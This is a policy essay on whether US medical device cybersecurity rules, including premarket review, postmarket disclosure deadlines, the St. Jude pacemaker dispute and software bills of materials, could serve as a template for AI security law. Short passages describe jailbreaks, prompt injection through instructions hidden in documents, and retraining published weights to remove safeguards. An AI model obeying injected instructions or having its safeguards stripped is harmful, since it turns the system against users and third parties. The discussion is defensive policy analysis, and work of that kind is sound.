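# Medical device cybersecurity regulation as a template for mandatory AI security requirements

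## Device clearance, model weights and the basic terms of security

Medical device cybersecurity regulation consists of the laws, reviews and official guidance that governments use to make manufacturers of pacemakers, infusion pumps, patient monitors and similar equipment protect their products against digital attack. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices and must clear or approve most of those above low risk before they can be sold. In 2014 the FDA issued guidance on security before sale, and in 2016 it issued guidance on security after sale. Congress later made part of this guidance binding. Since March 2023, Section 524B, an addition to device law, has required anyone seeking permission to sell an internet-capable device to submit a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the software inside.

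Thieves may try to copy the weights of a frontier artificial intelligence (AI) model, one of the most capable of its day. The weights are the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities. Attackers may also try to subvert or misuse a system already open to the public. Policymakers who want binding rules against either threat can look to the medical device industry, which already has such rules, and ask which of those rules would work for AI.

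### Routes to market

Congress set up the present system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, and the FDA sets stricter requirements for riskier devices. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes three classes. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, can do little harm, and most go on sale without review. Class II devices carry moderate risk. Class III devices sustain life, are implanted, or could otherwise cause unreasonable illness or injury.

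A manufacturer that needs the FDA's permission to market a device files a premarket submission. The usual route is the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market, in its intended use, its technology and, where needed, its tested performance. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate goes through a De Novo request. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently rather than by comparison with a predicate, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*.

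Comparison is by far the more common path. Norden and Rosecrans (2022) reported about 3,000 to 4,000 510(k) submissions a year, compared with 30 to 40 applications for premarket approval. A 510(k) still requires substantial documentation. The average file is now more than 1,000 pages long, over twice its length in 2009.

Under a comparative standard, a new device could match a predicate designed with no thought of attackers and still be vulnerable to attack. The FDA addresses this in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its current guidance on what submissions should contain, by counting new threats among the differences between the old device and the new one. In its example, reviewers notice that software running the alarms at a hospital's central nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat, and they ask for more data. If the data are inadequate,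 the FDA would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to its predicate, because nurses and doctors depend on accurate alarms. The agency can also stop old devices from serving as predicates. By its own count, it has done so for 1,758 devices since 1976, including 1,477 since the start of 2012.

### Reasonable assurance, before and after sale

All of these routes depend on "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, given its intended uses and adequate warnings. It is effective when it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. The eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* still included the section containing these rules in July 2026. The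 manufacturer has to supply the evidence, which can include controlled trials, well-documented case histories and reports of substantial experience with a device already in use. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not count as proof.

Security fits this standard awkwardly. The concepts of probable risk and intended use suit a device that wears out or misreads a signal. But an attacker picks the moment and uses the device in ways its maker never intended, so past failure rates are a poor guide to the next attack. The FDA handles this problem by classing the exploitation of known weaknesses as a reasonably foreseeable way for a device to fail, which designers therefore have to deal with. The agency also concedes that no device can be completely secure, so a reasonable assurance of security is a judgment that the manufacturer has sound defenses and procedures, not proof that attacks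 will fail.

The FDA's leverage over a device changes once it is sold. Before then, the agency can withhold permission to sell it. Afterwards, the manufacturer has postmarket duties. The FDA's *Postmarket Requirements (Devices)* lists these as including reporting malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, maintaining systems for tracking devices and, for some products, conducting follow-up studies. If a device on the market turns out to break the law, the company corrects or removes it through a recall, which the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* calls a voluntary action.

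Security depends heavily on what happens after a device is sold. In *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA argued that controls built in before sale can never be enough, because threats keep changing. To avoid discouraging repairs, the agency does not require advance notice of routine security updates, and manufacturers must report only the small subset of fixes for flaws that may endanger health. Both security guidances are advisory. The word "should" in them indicates a recommendation, and only a statute or regulation can impose a requirement.

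### Vulnerability, exploit and patch

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The FDA's definition covers weaknesses in procedures and human behavior as well as in software. The FDA uses "exploit" to mean an instance in which someone or something has used a vulnerability, accidentally or intentionally, in a way that could affect the device or the systems connected to it. Security engineers also use the word for the code or technique used to take advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that fixes the flaw.

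Suppose a company sells an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, and ships every unit with the same fixed service password. The password is a vulnerability. Anyone on the hospital's network who uses it to change the rate has carried out an exploit. After a researcher discovers the vulnerability and reports it, the company writes a patch that gives each pump its own password. Until the hospital installs the patch, it can move the pumps to a separate network, a defense outside the device that the FDA calls a compensating control.

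The flaw would be publicly recorded in the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that the catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. An organization authorized to issue CVE numbers would assign the pump's flaw an identifier made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. It would also add a brief description and references such as the company's advisory, which the CVE Program's *About CVE Records* lists as standard contents. A hospital that knows which pumps it owns, and which software version they run, can then look up whether the flaw affects them.

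A flaw gets a record only if somebody has found it, it is distinct enough to deserve its own number, and it belongs to an identifiable version of an identifiable product. A general tendency to misbehave that shows up differently each time therefore has no record.

The catalogue is also growing faster than most organizations can act on it. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's disclosures had passed that number. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat analysts reported in *Google* (Greig, 2026). The analysts counted only 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, though that was already more than the 127 in all of 2025. They also found that attackers were getting better at using AI to work out the original flaw from its patch. Published fixes have always shown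 attackers where to look, and AI shortens the time a hospital has to install them.

### Model weights, hosted and published

A modern AI model consists of a design, called the architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called the weights, which the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of data. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that has defined a scale of security levels for protecting weights, focused on weights over other parts of an AI system because they represent the whole cost of making it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, the thief needs only the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word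 or part of one).

Most commercial developers of frontier models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. Customers send text or images through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and get back the model's output but never the weights. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. Its developer can monitor how people use it, refuse requests, close accounts, and change the model or its safeguards for everyone at once.

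Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Each user then runs a private copy, which the developer cannot monitor. The developer can release a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it or take back the old one. RAND therefore saw no value in guarding particular copies of a public model, and treated the decision to publish as the time to weigh the risk. Theft can have the same effect without a decision to publish. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered.

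Medical devices are harder to fix than hosted models and easier to fix than published weights. The maker of a pump doesn't directly control it once it is in a hospital, but knows roughly who bought it and can send a patch that the hospital has good reason to install. A developer can fix a hosted model for every user with one change on its own servers. Published weights are much harder to fix, because the people most likely to abuse an old version are the least likely to replace it.

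Attackers' goals also differ between hosted models and models with published weights. An attacker may want to copy a hosted model's weights, which would let them run it with no monitoring and no refusals. An attacker may also want to make the running service do what its safeguards forbid, using an input known as a jailbreak, or turn it against its own user through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Prompt injection is more rewarding when the service can send email or operate other software. Nobody needs to steal published weights. A person who wants to misuse them can download them and retrain the model until its safeguards are gone, while a person who wants to harm others can attack products built on them or circulate a doctored copy.

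RAND limited its study to theft and copying, and set aside the misuse of legitimate access as a separate subject. This division is sensible because a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still run a service that any visitor could prompt to help with a crime.

### Patient safety and the secrecy of an asset

Device law, including its security rules, exists to protect patients. The FDA defines patient harm as physical injury or damage to health, including death. This excludes the loss of confidential information, even a patient's medical record, though the agency advises manufacturers to protect such data and notes that separate privacy laws may require them to. Its central term for a dangerous flaw is "uncontrolled risk", which means an unacceptable remaining risk of patient harm, so a flaw that only exposes confidential information cannot meet the definition.

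Other countries make a similar distinction. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compares ten regulatory documents from South Korea, the United States and the European Union. All three authorities ask manufacturers to protect confidentiality as well as the device's function. But the duty to report problems after sale depends largely on harm to patients, and companies often handle vulnerabilities and near misses through separate security procedures.

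Keeping a patient safe is a different aim from keeping an asset secret, as the theft of model weights shows. On the day of the theft, the model works exactly as before, so no user is injured and there is no malfunction to report. The danger is what the thief or a buyer may do months later with a capable model and no safeguards. That is also a safety concern, and RAND treats it as one of possible national importance, but a regulator who waited for evidence of injury would learn of the theft too late to undo it.

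Attacks on a deployed AI system are more like attacks on medical devices. Prompt injection resembles an attack on the infusion pump, because an outsider interferes with a product and harms the person relying on it. Device rules assume that the user is the person to protect, which doesn't fit jailbreaks, where the attacker is usually the customer and the potential victim is a third party who may never have used the product.

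### The questions put to each case

The incidents, laws and enforcement actions that shaped the device rules each gave rise to a duty or exposed the limits of one. Five questions apply to every duty:

1. What does it require the manufacturer to do?
2. What problem does it answer?
3. Who checks compliance, and when?
4. What does it presuppose?
5. Does that hold for model weights, and does it hold for deployed AI systems?

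In the FDA's nursing-station alarm example, an intruder on the hospital network could forge or suppress an alarm, so the alarm traffic must be encrypted, and FDA reviewers check for this before sale. This process assumes that the product is not sold until it is cleared, that someone has identified the threat, that an older device exists for comparison, and that engineers already know how to build the remedy.

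A security check at the point of sale comes too late for model weights, because a developer may never sell them or let them leave its servers, and a thief can take them as soon as training ends. An inspector could examine a deployed system at launch, but the need for a reliable remedy is harder to meet. Encryption is a standard tool with published specifications, so a reviewer can see whether a device manufacturer has used it properly. Before a regulator could demand protection against jailbreaks in the same way, someone would have to show that a comparably dependable defense exists.

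## The St. Jude pacemakers and the duty to disclose flaws

Doctors worried about attacks on implants before regulators had written rules about such attacks. In 2007 they switched off the wireless features of US Vice President Dick Cheney's heart device to keep hackers out, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. The following year American computer scientists and a cardiologist showed that such an attack was possible. In a laboratory, they used radio equipment to read patient data from a commercial defibrillator, an implant that shocks a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm. They then changed its settings and made it deliver a shock, though only from a few centimeters away. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, took control of his own insulin pump by radio.

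Medical needs partly explain why these devices were so open to attack. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (Deb, Lupu et al., 2025) gives the example of a hospital ventilator. A password would make it harder to hijack, but the patient could die if a caregiver forgot the password in an emergency.

The FDA issued its first public warning about medical device cybersecurity in June 2013, urging manufacturers to avoid fixed passwords and deliver security patches promptly. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) counted 18 such warnings up to January 2025, 17 of them about high-severity flaws. The FDA knew of no patient injured or killed because of these flaws, and acted on what researchers had shown to be possible.

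The FDA then issued guidance for new devices on October 2, 2014, according to *FDA's Expanding Views on Cybersecurity and Medical Devices*, a note by the law firm Troutman. It advised manufacturers to address security while designing a device by identifying what needed protecting and from whom, estimating the likelihood of an attack and its effect on patients, choosing defenses, and deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The guidance could do little for the pumps and implants already in use.

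The FDA's response to flaws in Hospira's infusion pumps showed how little it could do about insecure devices already in use. In May 2015 the agency warned that intruders could change the doses delivered by Hospira's LifeCare pumps, and it advised hospitals to isolate them from the internet and from untrusted networks. That July it strongly encouraged hospitals to switch from another Hospira pump, the Symbiq, to other pumps because an intruder could reach it through a hospital's network. The FDA had never before advised hospitals to stop using a device because of a security flaw. Hospira had already stopped making the Symbiq for other reasons, so it had few sales to lose, and hospitals had to find the replacements.

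### MedSec, Muddy Waters and St. Jude

In 2016 MedSec, a healthcare security company, assessed pacemakers and defibrillators from the major manufacturers and concluded that those made by St. Jude Medical, of St. Paul, Minnesota, were dangerously insecure. Security researchers customarily report flaws to the manufacturer privately and give it time to prepare a fix, but MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, a short-selling investment firm run by Carson Block. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Block said that MedSec had approached him about three months before he published (Lincoln Daily News, 2016). The two firms had a financial arrangement.

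Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016, and announced that it had bet against St. Jude's shares. The allegations centered on Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that collects data from a patient's implant and sends it to the doctor. According to Muddy Waters and MedSec, an attacker could use the transmitter to make the implant pace too fast or to drain its battery. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. Abbott Laboratories was in the process of buying the company for $25 billion, under a deal agreed in April.

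Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist at the University of Chicago, was recommending that his patients unplug their transmitters, according to the Muddy Waters report as republished by Hedge Fund Alpha. Nayak was also MedSec's medical adviser and a member of its board. Unplugging a transmitter closed one route to the implant, but it also stopped the doctor from monitoring the heart remotely and kept the transmitter from receiving St. Jude's automatic security updates.

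St. Jude's chief technology officer called the allegations "absolutely untrue". A day later the company gave a narrower defense, saying that most of the observations concerned older transmitters that had not received its security updates (*St. Jude Calls Report of Cyber Flaw in Heart Monitors*, Fortune, 2016). Researchers at the University of Michigan then recreated the conditions Muddy Waters had described and concluded that its report had not proved the flaws existed (Pressman, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*, 2016).

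On September 7 St. Jude sued both firms for defamation, alleging that they had spread false information to drive down its share price. The defendants responded in October with a report from Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, which found their statements "by and large, accurate", as Lincoln Daily News reported. Bishop Fox also concluded that hackers could use the transmitters to attack the implants.

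By then each side had technical experts behind it, and patients had no obvious way to tell which was right. The FDA settled the main point on January 9, 2017, when it confirmed that an intruder could use flaws in the transmitter to reach a patient's implant, change its programming, run down its battery or trigger inappropriate pacing and shocks. St. Jude, which Abbott had just acquired, released a patch that transmitters would install automatically. The FDA told patients to keep their transmitters plugged in and connected, the opposite of Nayak's advice.

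The FDA's confirmation showed that St. Jude's blanket denial was wrong, but it did not prove every claim by Muddy Waters. Nor did it refute the Michigan team's criticism that the published evidence fell short of proof, since a flaw can be real even when the first public demonstration of it is unconvincing.

### A patch for a beating heart

Repairing the pacemakers themselves took longer. On August 28, 2017, Abbott released new firmware, the software built into the device. The next day the US government published a technical advisory that credited MedSec with finding the flaws. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), named for the federal cybersecurity agency that now hosts it, describes three:

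- An attacker could get around the check that a pacemaker uses to decide whether a command comes from an authorized source.
- Nothing limited how many times a stranger could wake the pacemaker's radio, so an attacker could drain the battery by calling it repeatedly.
- Two older models sent patient information by radio without encryption.

An attacker would have had to be highly skilled and close to the patient. MedSec and others had publicly demonstrated the attacks, but no ready-made attack code was circulating.

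Abbott could not send this patch over the internet. The patient had to visit a clinic, where a doctor or technician held a wand over the implant for about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode, pacing at a fixed 67 beats per minute, and it was supposed to return to the patient's own settings afterwards. In Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), a letter to doctors, the company estimated how often the process would go wrong, based on its earlier firmware updates. About 465,000 people in the United States had the affected pacemakers. If every one of them had taken the update, Abbott's rates would have meant the following:

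| Malfunction | Abbott's estimated rate | Expected cases among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker reloads its old firmware after an incomplete update | 0.161% | about 749 |
| Pacemaker loses the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

Fourteen is a rough figure, since a rate rounded to 0.003% could mean about 12 to 16 cases. Most patients would survive a complete failure, because many pacemakers pace the heart only when it slows down. For a "pacing-dependent" patient, whose heart cannot keep an adequate rhythm on its own, the same failure could be fatal within minutes. Abbott therefore advised doctors to consider updating these patients' pacemakers at a facility that could provide temporary pacing and replace the implant. Neither Abbott nor the FDA recommended replacing pacemakers as a precaution.

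This is why a patch can be a medical risk. If an update crashes an office computer, someone can restart it, but a pacemaker is in use while the technician updates its software, and if the new software fails, the patient may need surgery. The patients who most need protection from an attacker who could stop their pacing are also the ones a failed update would hurt most.

Some hospitals, including NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell Medical Center and Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, did not recommend the update. Steven Zweibel, who ran Hartford's heart rhythm service, put a patient's chance of being hacked at one in a billion. On that figure, the update was about 30,000 times more likely to disable a pacemaker than a hacker was. But his figure was a guess, because there were no known attacks on patients' pacemakers from which to calculate a rate. A working attack kit posted online could also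 have raised the danger for every patient without the update at once, whereas update failures would have happened one at a time, in clinics, with staff present.

Suzanne Schwartz, the FDA official responsible for the issue, called the risk from the flaws "unacceptable" and warned doctors not to assume that hacking was too unlikely to matter. She acknowledged that the FDA could not force patients to get the update. By October 2017 the agency had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none involving serious harm. Several described the pacemaker going into backup mode, which it was designed to do.

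Uptake was modest. According to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, one study found that 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, which left the other 75% with unpatched devices. None of the updates caused a pacing failure. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the rarest malfunction, since Abbott's rate implies one complete failure in roughly 33,000 updates.

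Abbott extended the protection to its implanted defibrillators in April 2018, again through clinic visits. The risk during the update was greater for these devices because a defibrillator in backup mode might be unable to pace or shock the heart, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported. Some older devices could not accept the new firmware, but doctors could turn off their radio communication instead.

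### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The FDA issued its guidance on security after sale on December 28, 2016, during the St. Jude dispute. The dispute was an early test of the policy but did not prompt it, since the agency had published a draft that January, months before the Muddy Waters report.

The guidance asks a manufacturer that learns of a flaw to assess its exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use it, and how severely a successful attack could harm a patient. The manufacturer rates severity as negligible (temporary discomfort), minor, serious, critical or catastrophic (death). It then combines the two assessments to decide whether the risk to patients is controlled, meaning acceptably low, or uncontrolled. The FDA accepted that some cases would be unclear, but still asked manufacturers to choose one or the other.

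The FDA considers a device's existing defenses when judging whether a flaw's risk is controlled. In one of its examples, a device has an unused open communication port, but its design stops anyone from loading software through the port remotely. The risk is controlled, so the manufacturer can close the port in a routine update. In another example, a device has the same open port but lacks that protection. An attacker could replace the software that keeps the device safe, so the risk is uncontrolled and the manufacturer must act quickly.

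Exploitability is harder to judge, as the argument over the pacemakers showed. When nobody knows how likely an attack is, conventional device safety analysis allows engineers to assume a reasonable worst case, or even to treat the attack as certain. A doctor who treated an attack as certain would give every patient the update, and one who put the chance at one in a billion would give it to none. The FDA recommended using a scoring system instead, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether the attacker must be nearby and how complicated the attack is. The score measures how hard an attack would be, but not how many people want to carry one out.

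The government's advisory scored the pacemakers' faulty authorization check at 7.5, the battery-draining flaw at 5.3 and the unencrypted data at 3.1. The unencrypted data would count as a controlled risk whatever its score, because it exposed only information. The faulty authorization could let an attacker stop a pacemaker, and the FDA defines uncontrolled risk with the same word Schwartz used, "unacceptable."

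The 2016 guidance offered not to enforce the duty to report a fix for an uncontrolled risk if the company met four conditions:

1. The company knows of no deaths or serious injuries connected with the flaw.
2. Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, it tells customers, describes any stopgap protections and draws up a plan for a remedy.
3. Within 60 days it fixes the flaw, checks that the fix works and distributes it.
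4. It belongs to an organization through which companies share information about threats, and passes on what it tells customers.

The draft had been stricter, with a single 30-day limit for both the notice and the remedy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on Postmarket Cybersecurity for Medical Devices* (2016). The final version separated the two so that a company could warn hospitals before it had a patch, and hospitals could isolate the device in the meantime. A company that left an uncontrolled risk in place could face enforcement action.

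Acting quickly spared a company only one kind of report, but the deadlines gave the public a measure of prompt action. In the FDA's own example, an unauthorized person could reprogram a pacemaker or similar implant because of a fixed password, and the hypothetical manufacturer delivered an emergency patch within 60 days. St. Jude's transmitter patch arrived 137 days after the Muddy Waters report, and its pacemaker firmware took just over a year. The comparison does not show a violation, because the guidance did not yet exist when the report came out and St. Jude complained that it had not been given a detailed account of the findings. Still, it suggests that 60 days is ambitious for software in life-sustaining devices.

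These deadlines make sense only when there is a specific flaw, a fix that engineers can build in weeks and a way of getting it to users. Stolen model weights don't meet these conditions because no fix can make them secret again, although an early warning might help governments and other companies prepare. Delivering a fix is far easier for a hosted model than it was for pacemakers, but building one is difficult. Blocking one reported jailbreak may leave a reworded version working, so the developer could meet a 60-day deadline without removing the weakness.

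### The argument over disclosure for profit

The 2016 guidance also recommended that manufacturers adopt a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy. Under such a policy, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the manufacturer acknowledges the report, investigates and prepares a fix or a workaround. The details then become public. The FDA had recognized two international standards that manufacturers could follow, one on receiving and publishing reports and one on handling them internally. Section 524B later required a plan for coordinated disclosure.

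MedSec had deliberately avoided this process. Its chief executive, Justine Bone, expected criticism for working with a short seller, but argued that nothing else would make St. Jude act and that patients had a right to know about the risks they faced. She had a point, because a manufacturer that receives a private report can delay, dispute it or do nothing without patients ever finding out. A fall in the share price is more likely to get directors' attention than an email to the engineering department. Short selling can also pay for research that a manufacturer would rather not fund.

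St. Jude's chief executive, Michael Rousseau, said that the lawsuit was meant to deter people who sought to profit by frightening patients and "circumventing appropriate and established channels", according to Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016). The company's complaint about motive was fair, even though its denial of the flaws did not hold up. A short seller makes money when the price falls, whether or not anyone repairs the device, so it has a reason to describe a flaw in the most frightening terms and to publish before a fix exists. St. Jude's shares fell further on the first day, but by September 6 they were only about 4% below their level before the report, and Abbott went ahead with the purchase.

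Patients had interests that neither side fully represented. They needed to know about the danger, but in August 2016 they learned of it from a party that stood to gain from their alarm, and the manufacturer told them there was nothing to worry about. No patch was available, and the one protective step on offer would have meant losing remote monitoring. A year later, with a patch available, some doctors still did not mention it. John Mandrola, a heart specialist in Louisville, Kentucky, said he would discuss the update only with patients who asked. John Lando, a retired communications worker in New York State, thought it unlikely that anyone would hack his pacemaker but got the update anyway because he would "rather be safe than sorry." It took minutes.

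In MedSec's defense, the flaws were real and St. Jude and Abbott fixed them, but nobody can show that a private report would have been slower, because MedSec never tried one. A stronger defense is that in the summer of 2016 the FDA's deadlines existed only in draft, and researchers had no agreed point at which a manufacturer's silence justified going public. The final guidance set one, and researchers who find flaws in AI models need something similar. The FDA's authority extends to manufacturers, however, so it could ask St. Jude to accept reports and act on them within 60 days but could not make MedSec send one.

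## WannaCry, URGENT/11 and the software bill of materials

The pacemaker dispute concerned one company's products, and everyone involved knew which ones. But much of the software in a medical device comes from outside suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's code can put many manufacturers' products at risk. The WannaCry attack in 2017 and the URGENT/11 vulnerabilities in 2019 showed how hard it was to identify the affected products.

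### WannaCry in English hospitals

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer until the owner pays. It spread automatically between machines by exploiting a weakness in Windows file sharing. England's National Health Service (NHS) was not its specific target, but the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run NHS hospitals and other services, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals diverted emergency patients. No NHS organization reported harm to a patient.

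Microsoft had released a patch in March, and NHS officials had sent alerts in March and April asking trusts to install it. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which the patch would have protected. Medical equipment was harder to patch. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in, which Microsoft no longer patched. Vendors generally managed the scanners' software, so hospitals could not update it themselves, and vendor support was often poor. NHS England counted 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total. That figure excludes machines that hospitals disconnected as a precaution. Disconnecting them also disrupted care, because staff could not send scans to doctors elsewhere in the building.

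WannaCry only partly supports the case for software lists. Hospitals could have protected the XP scanners by isolating them from the rest of the network, though this would have required some manual work. Staff first had to know which scanners contained Windows XP, and they could have learned this from a list of each device's software. Such a list would have done little to protect the Windows 7 computers, because the patch was available and the trusts had been told to install it.

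### Eleven flaws in a shared component

URGENT/11 is a stronger case. In July 2019 Armis, a company that sells security for connected devices, announced 11 vulnerabilities in IPnet, software that lets a device communicate over a network. The announcement focused on VxWorks, an operating system for specialized equipment. Wind River owned both VxWorks and IPnet. A hospital using Armis's product then found the same flaws in one of its infusion pumps, BD's Alaris PC Unit, which ran ENEA's OSE operating system instead of VxWorks. Armis (2019) confirmed the finding with BD and identified other operating systems that had used IPnet.

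IPnet's original developer, Interpeak, had licensed it to several operating system companies before Wind River bought Interpeak. CISA's *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack* (2019) reports that ENEA may have bundled IPnet with its OSE operating system from 2004 to 2006 and replaced it in 2007, and that Green Hills Software offered it as an add-on from 2003 to 2006. A device manufacturer that bought one of these operating systems could easily not have known whose networking code came with it. By January 2020, one operating system supplier still had not answered CISA's questions.

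On October 1, 2019, the FDA warned that an attacker could use the URGENT/11 flaws to take control of a medical device remotely, and that the device might treat the attack as normal network traffic. Manufacturers had already identified an imaging system, an infusion pump and an anesthesia machine as affected, and the agency expected them to find more. The FDA (2019) advised patients to ask their doctors about their own devices, but cautioned that doctors might not know yet. Neither Armis nor the FDA knew of any real attack, although Armis researchers had taken over a bedside patient monitor in a demonstration that August.

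### What an SBOM contains

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including components inside other components. In 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, set seven minimum fields for an SBOM. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) explains each one. The table shows how the fields might look for IPnet in an imaginary infusion pump, with an invented version number and date.

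| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Interpeak |
| Component name | IPnet |
| Version | 6.0 |
| Other unique identifier | A standard code that vulnerability databases use for IPnet 6.0 |
| Dependency relationship | Included in the OSE operating system, which is included in the pump's software |
| Author of the SBOM data | The pump's manufacturer |
| Timestamp | March 1, 2026, 09:00 |

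The dependency field would have exposed the Alaris problem, because it links the pump to a component its manufacturer did not choose directly.

Manufacturers usually write SBOMs in one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the software security nonprofit OWASP. Programs can read both. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) reproduces part of a CycloneDX file for a face recognition project. One entry gives a component's name, version and license, and an identifier made up of the name, the version and the public catalogue the component came from.

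The FDA asks for two more facts about each component, which are whether its maker still maintains it (actively maintained, no longer maintained or abandoned) and when support ends. These facts can warn a hospital about a component before anyone finds a flaw in it. IPnet's vendor may have stopped supporting it, but some manufacturers held licenses that let them keep using it, so listing its support status could have marked it as a risk before July 2019. The FDA also asks manufacturers to identify every known vulnerability in the device and its components, assess the danger of each and describe the defenses. A manufacturer that cannot supply the SBOM information should explain why.

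### Matching one flaw against five devices

Suppose a hospital learns of CVE-2019-12255, one of the URGENT/11 flaws. When the marker that flags part of a network message as urgent is set to zero, a calculation in IPnet drops below zero and wraps around to an enormous number, which can let an attacker corrupt the device's memory. CISA listed all versions of IPnet as affected, so the hospital's security team searches its SBOMs for "IPnet".

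| Device | SBOM entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump | OSE, containing IPnet | Match |
| Patient monitor | VxWorks, containing IPnet | Match |
| Ventilator | OSE, containing OSENet (the replacement ENEA adopted in 2007) | No match |
| Anesthesia machine | OSE, with nothing listed beneath it | Unknown |
| Ultrasound scanner | No SBOM | Unknown |

Searching only for VxWorks, the operating system at the center of the first announcement, would have missed the infusion pump, and searching for OSE would have flagged the ventilator unnecessarily. Searching for the vulnerable component by name avoids both errors, so the team can turn to the pump and the monitor within minutes. It still has to ask two manufacturers about the other devices. It cannot assume the anesthesia machine is safe, because an empty entry may mean only that nobody checked which components its operating system contains.

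A match between a device's software bill of materials and a known flaw does not establish that an attacker can use the flaw in that device. BD's *Interpeak IPNET TCP IP stack vulnerability* (2019), a bulletin on the Alaris pump, reports that three URGENT/11 flaws were present in the version of IPnet that BD used. One could not affect the pump because BD had not enabled the relevant function, and none applied at hospitals that did not use the pump's wireless connection.

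CVE-2019-12255 could affect BD's pump. An attacker would have to get onto the hospital's network, find the pump, impersonate the server it communicated with and send it malicious messages. BD expected this to set off a loud alarm and lock the keypad while the infusion continued, but warned that a patient could still be harmed if staff interrupted treatment by restarting the pump to clear the alarm. In theory an attacker could also change the treatment, but only after six further advanced steps, and BD's engineers could not reproduce this. Wind River had scored the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, whereas BD considered harm unlikely. Both judgments can be reasonable, since the score describes the component in general and BD was assessing one pump. But BD also had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, and a hospital could not easily check that assessment.

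Manufacturers can publish this kind of assessment in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a separate document linked to the SBOM, as *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) explains. Keeping the two separate makes sense because the list of components changes only when the software does, while researchers may report a new flaw in an old component at any time.

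Hospitals that found an affected pump still had to wait for a fix. BD announced corrected software in August 2022, almost three years after its first bulletin. Until then, it advised hospitals to put a firewall between the pump and its server and to block messages carrying the urgent marker.

### From a recommendation to a legal duty

The idea of requiring SBOMs for medical devices predates URGENT/11. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, a cybersecurity task force at the US Department of Health and Human Services recommended that manufacturers and developers create them. That November, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the department for a plan to put them into use, and the American Medical Association wrote in support in May 2018, according to *Building resilient medical technology supply chains with a software bill of materials*.

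In October 2018 the FDA published draft guidance that asked manufacturers for a "cybersecurity bill of materials" covering both hardware and software. The NTIA had begun work on SBOMs that summer, including a health care pilot in which device manufacturers produced SBOMs and hospitals tried using them to buy equipment and manage vulnerabilities. The pilot showed that the exchange could work, but the participants were volunteers with an interest in its success. In May 2021 a presidential executive order brought SBOMs into federal software purchasing, and the NTIA then published the minimum fields for an SBOM. The FDA dropped hardware from its proposal in a new draft in 2022.

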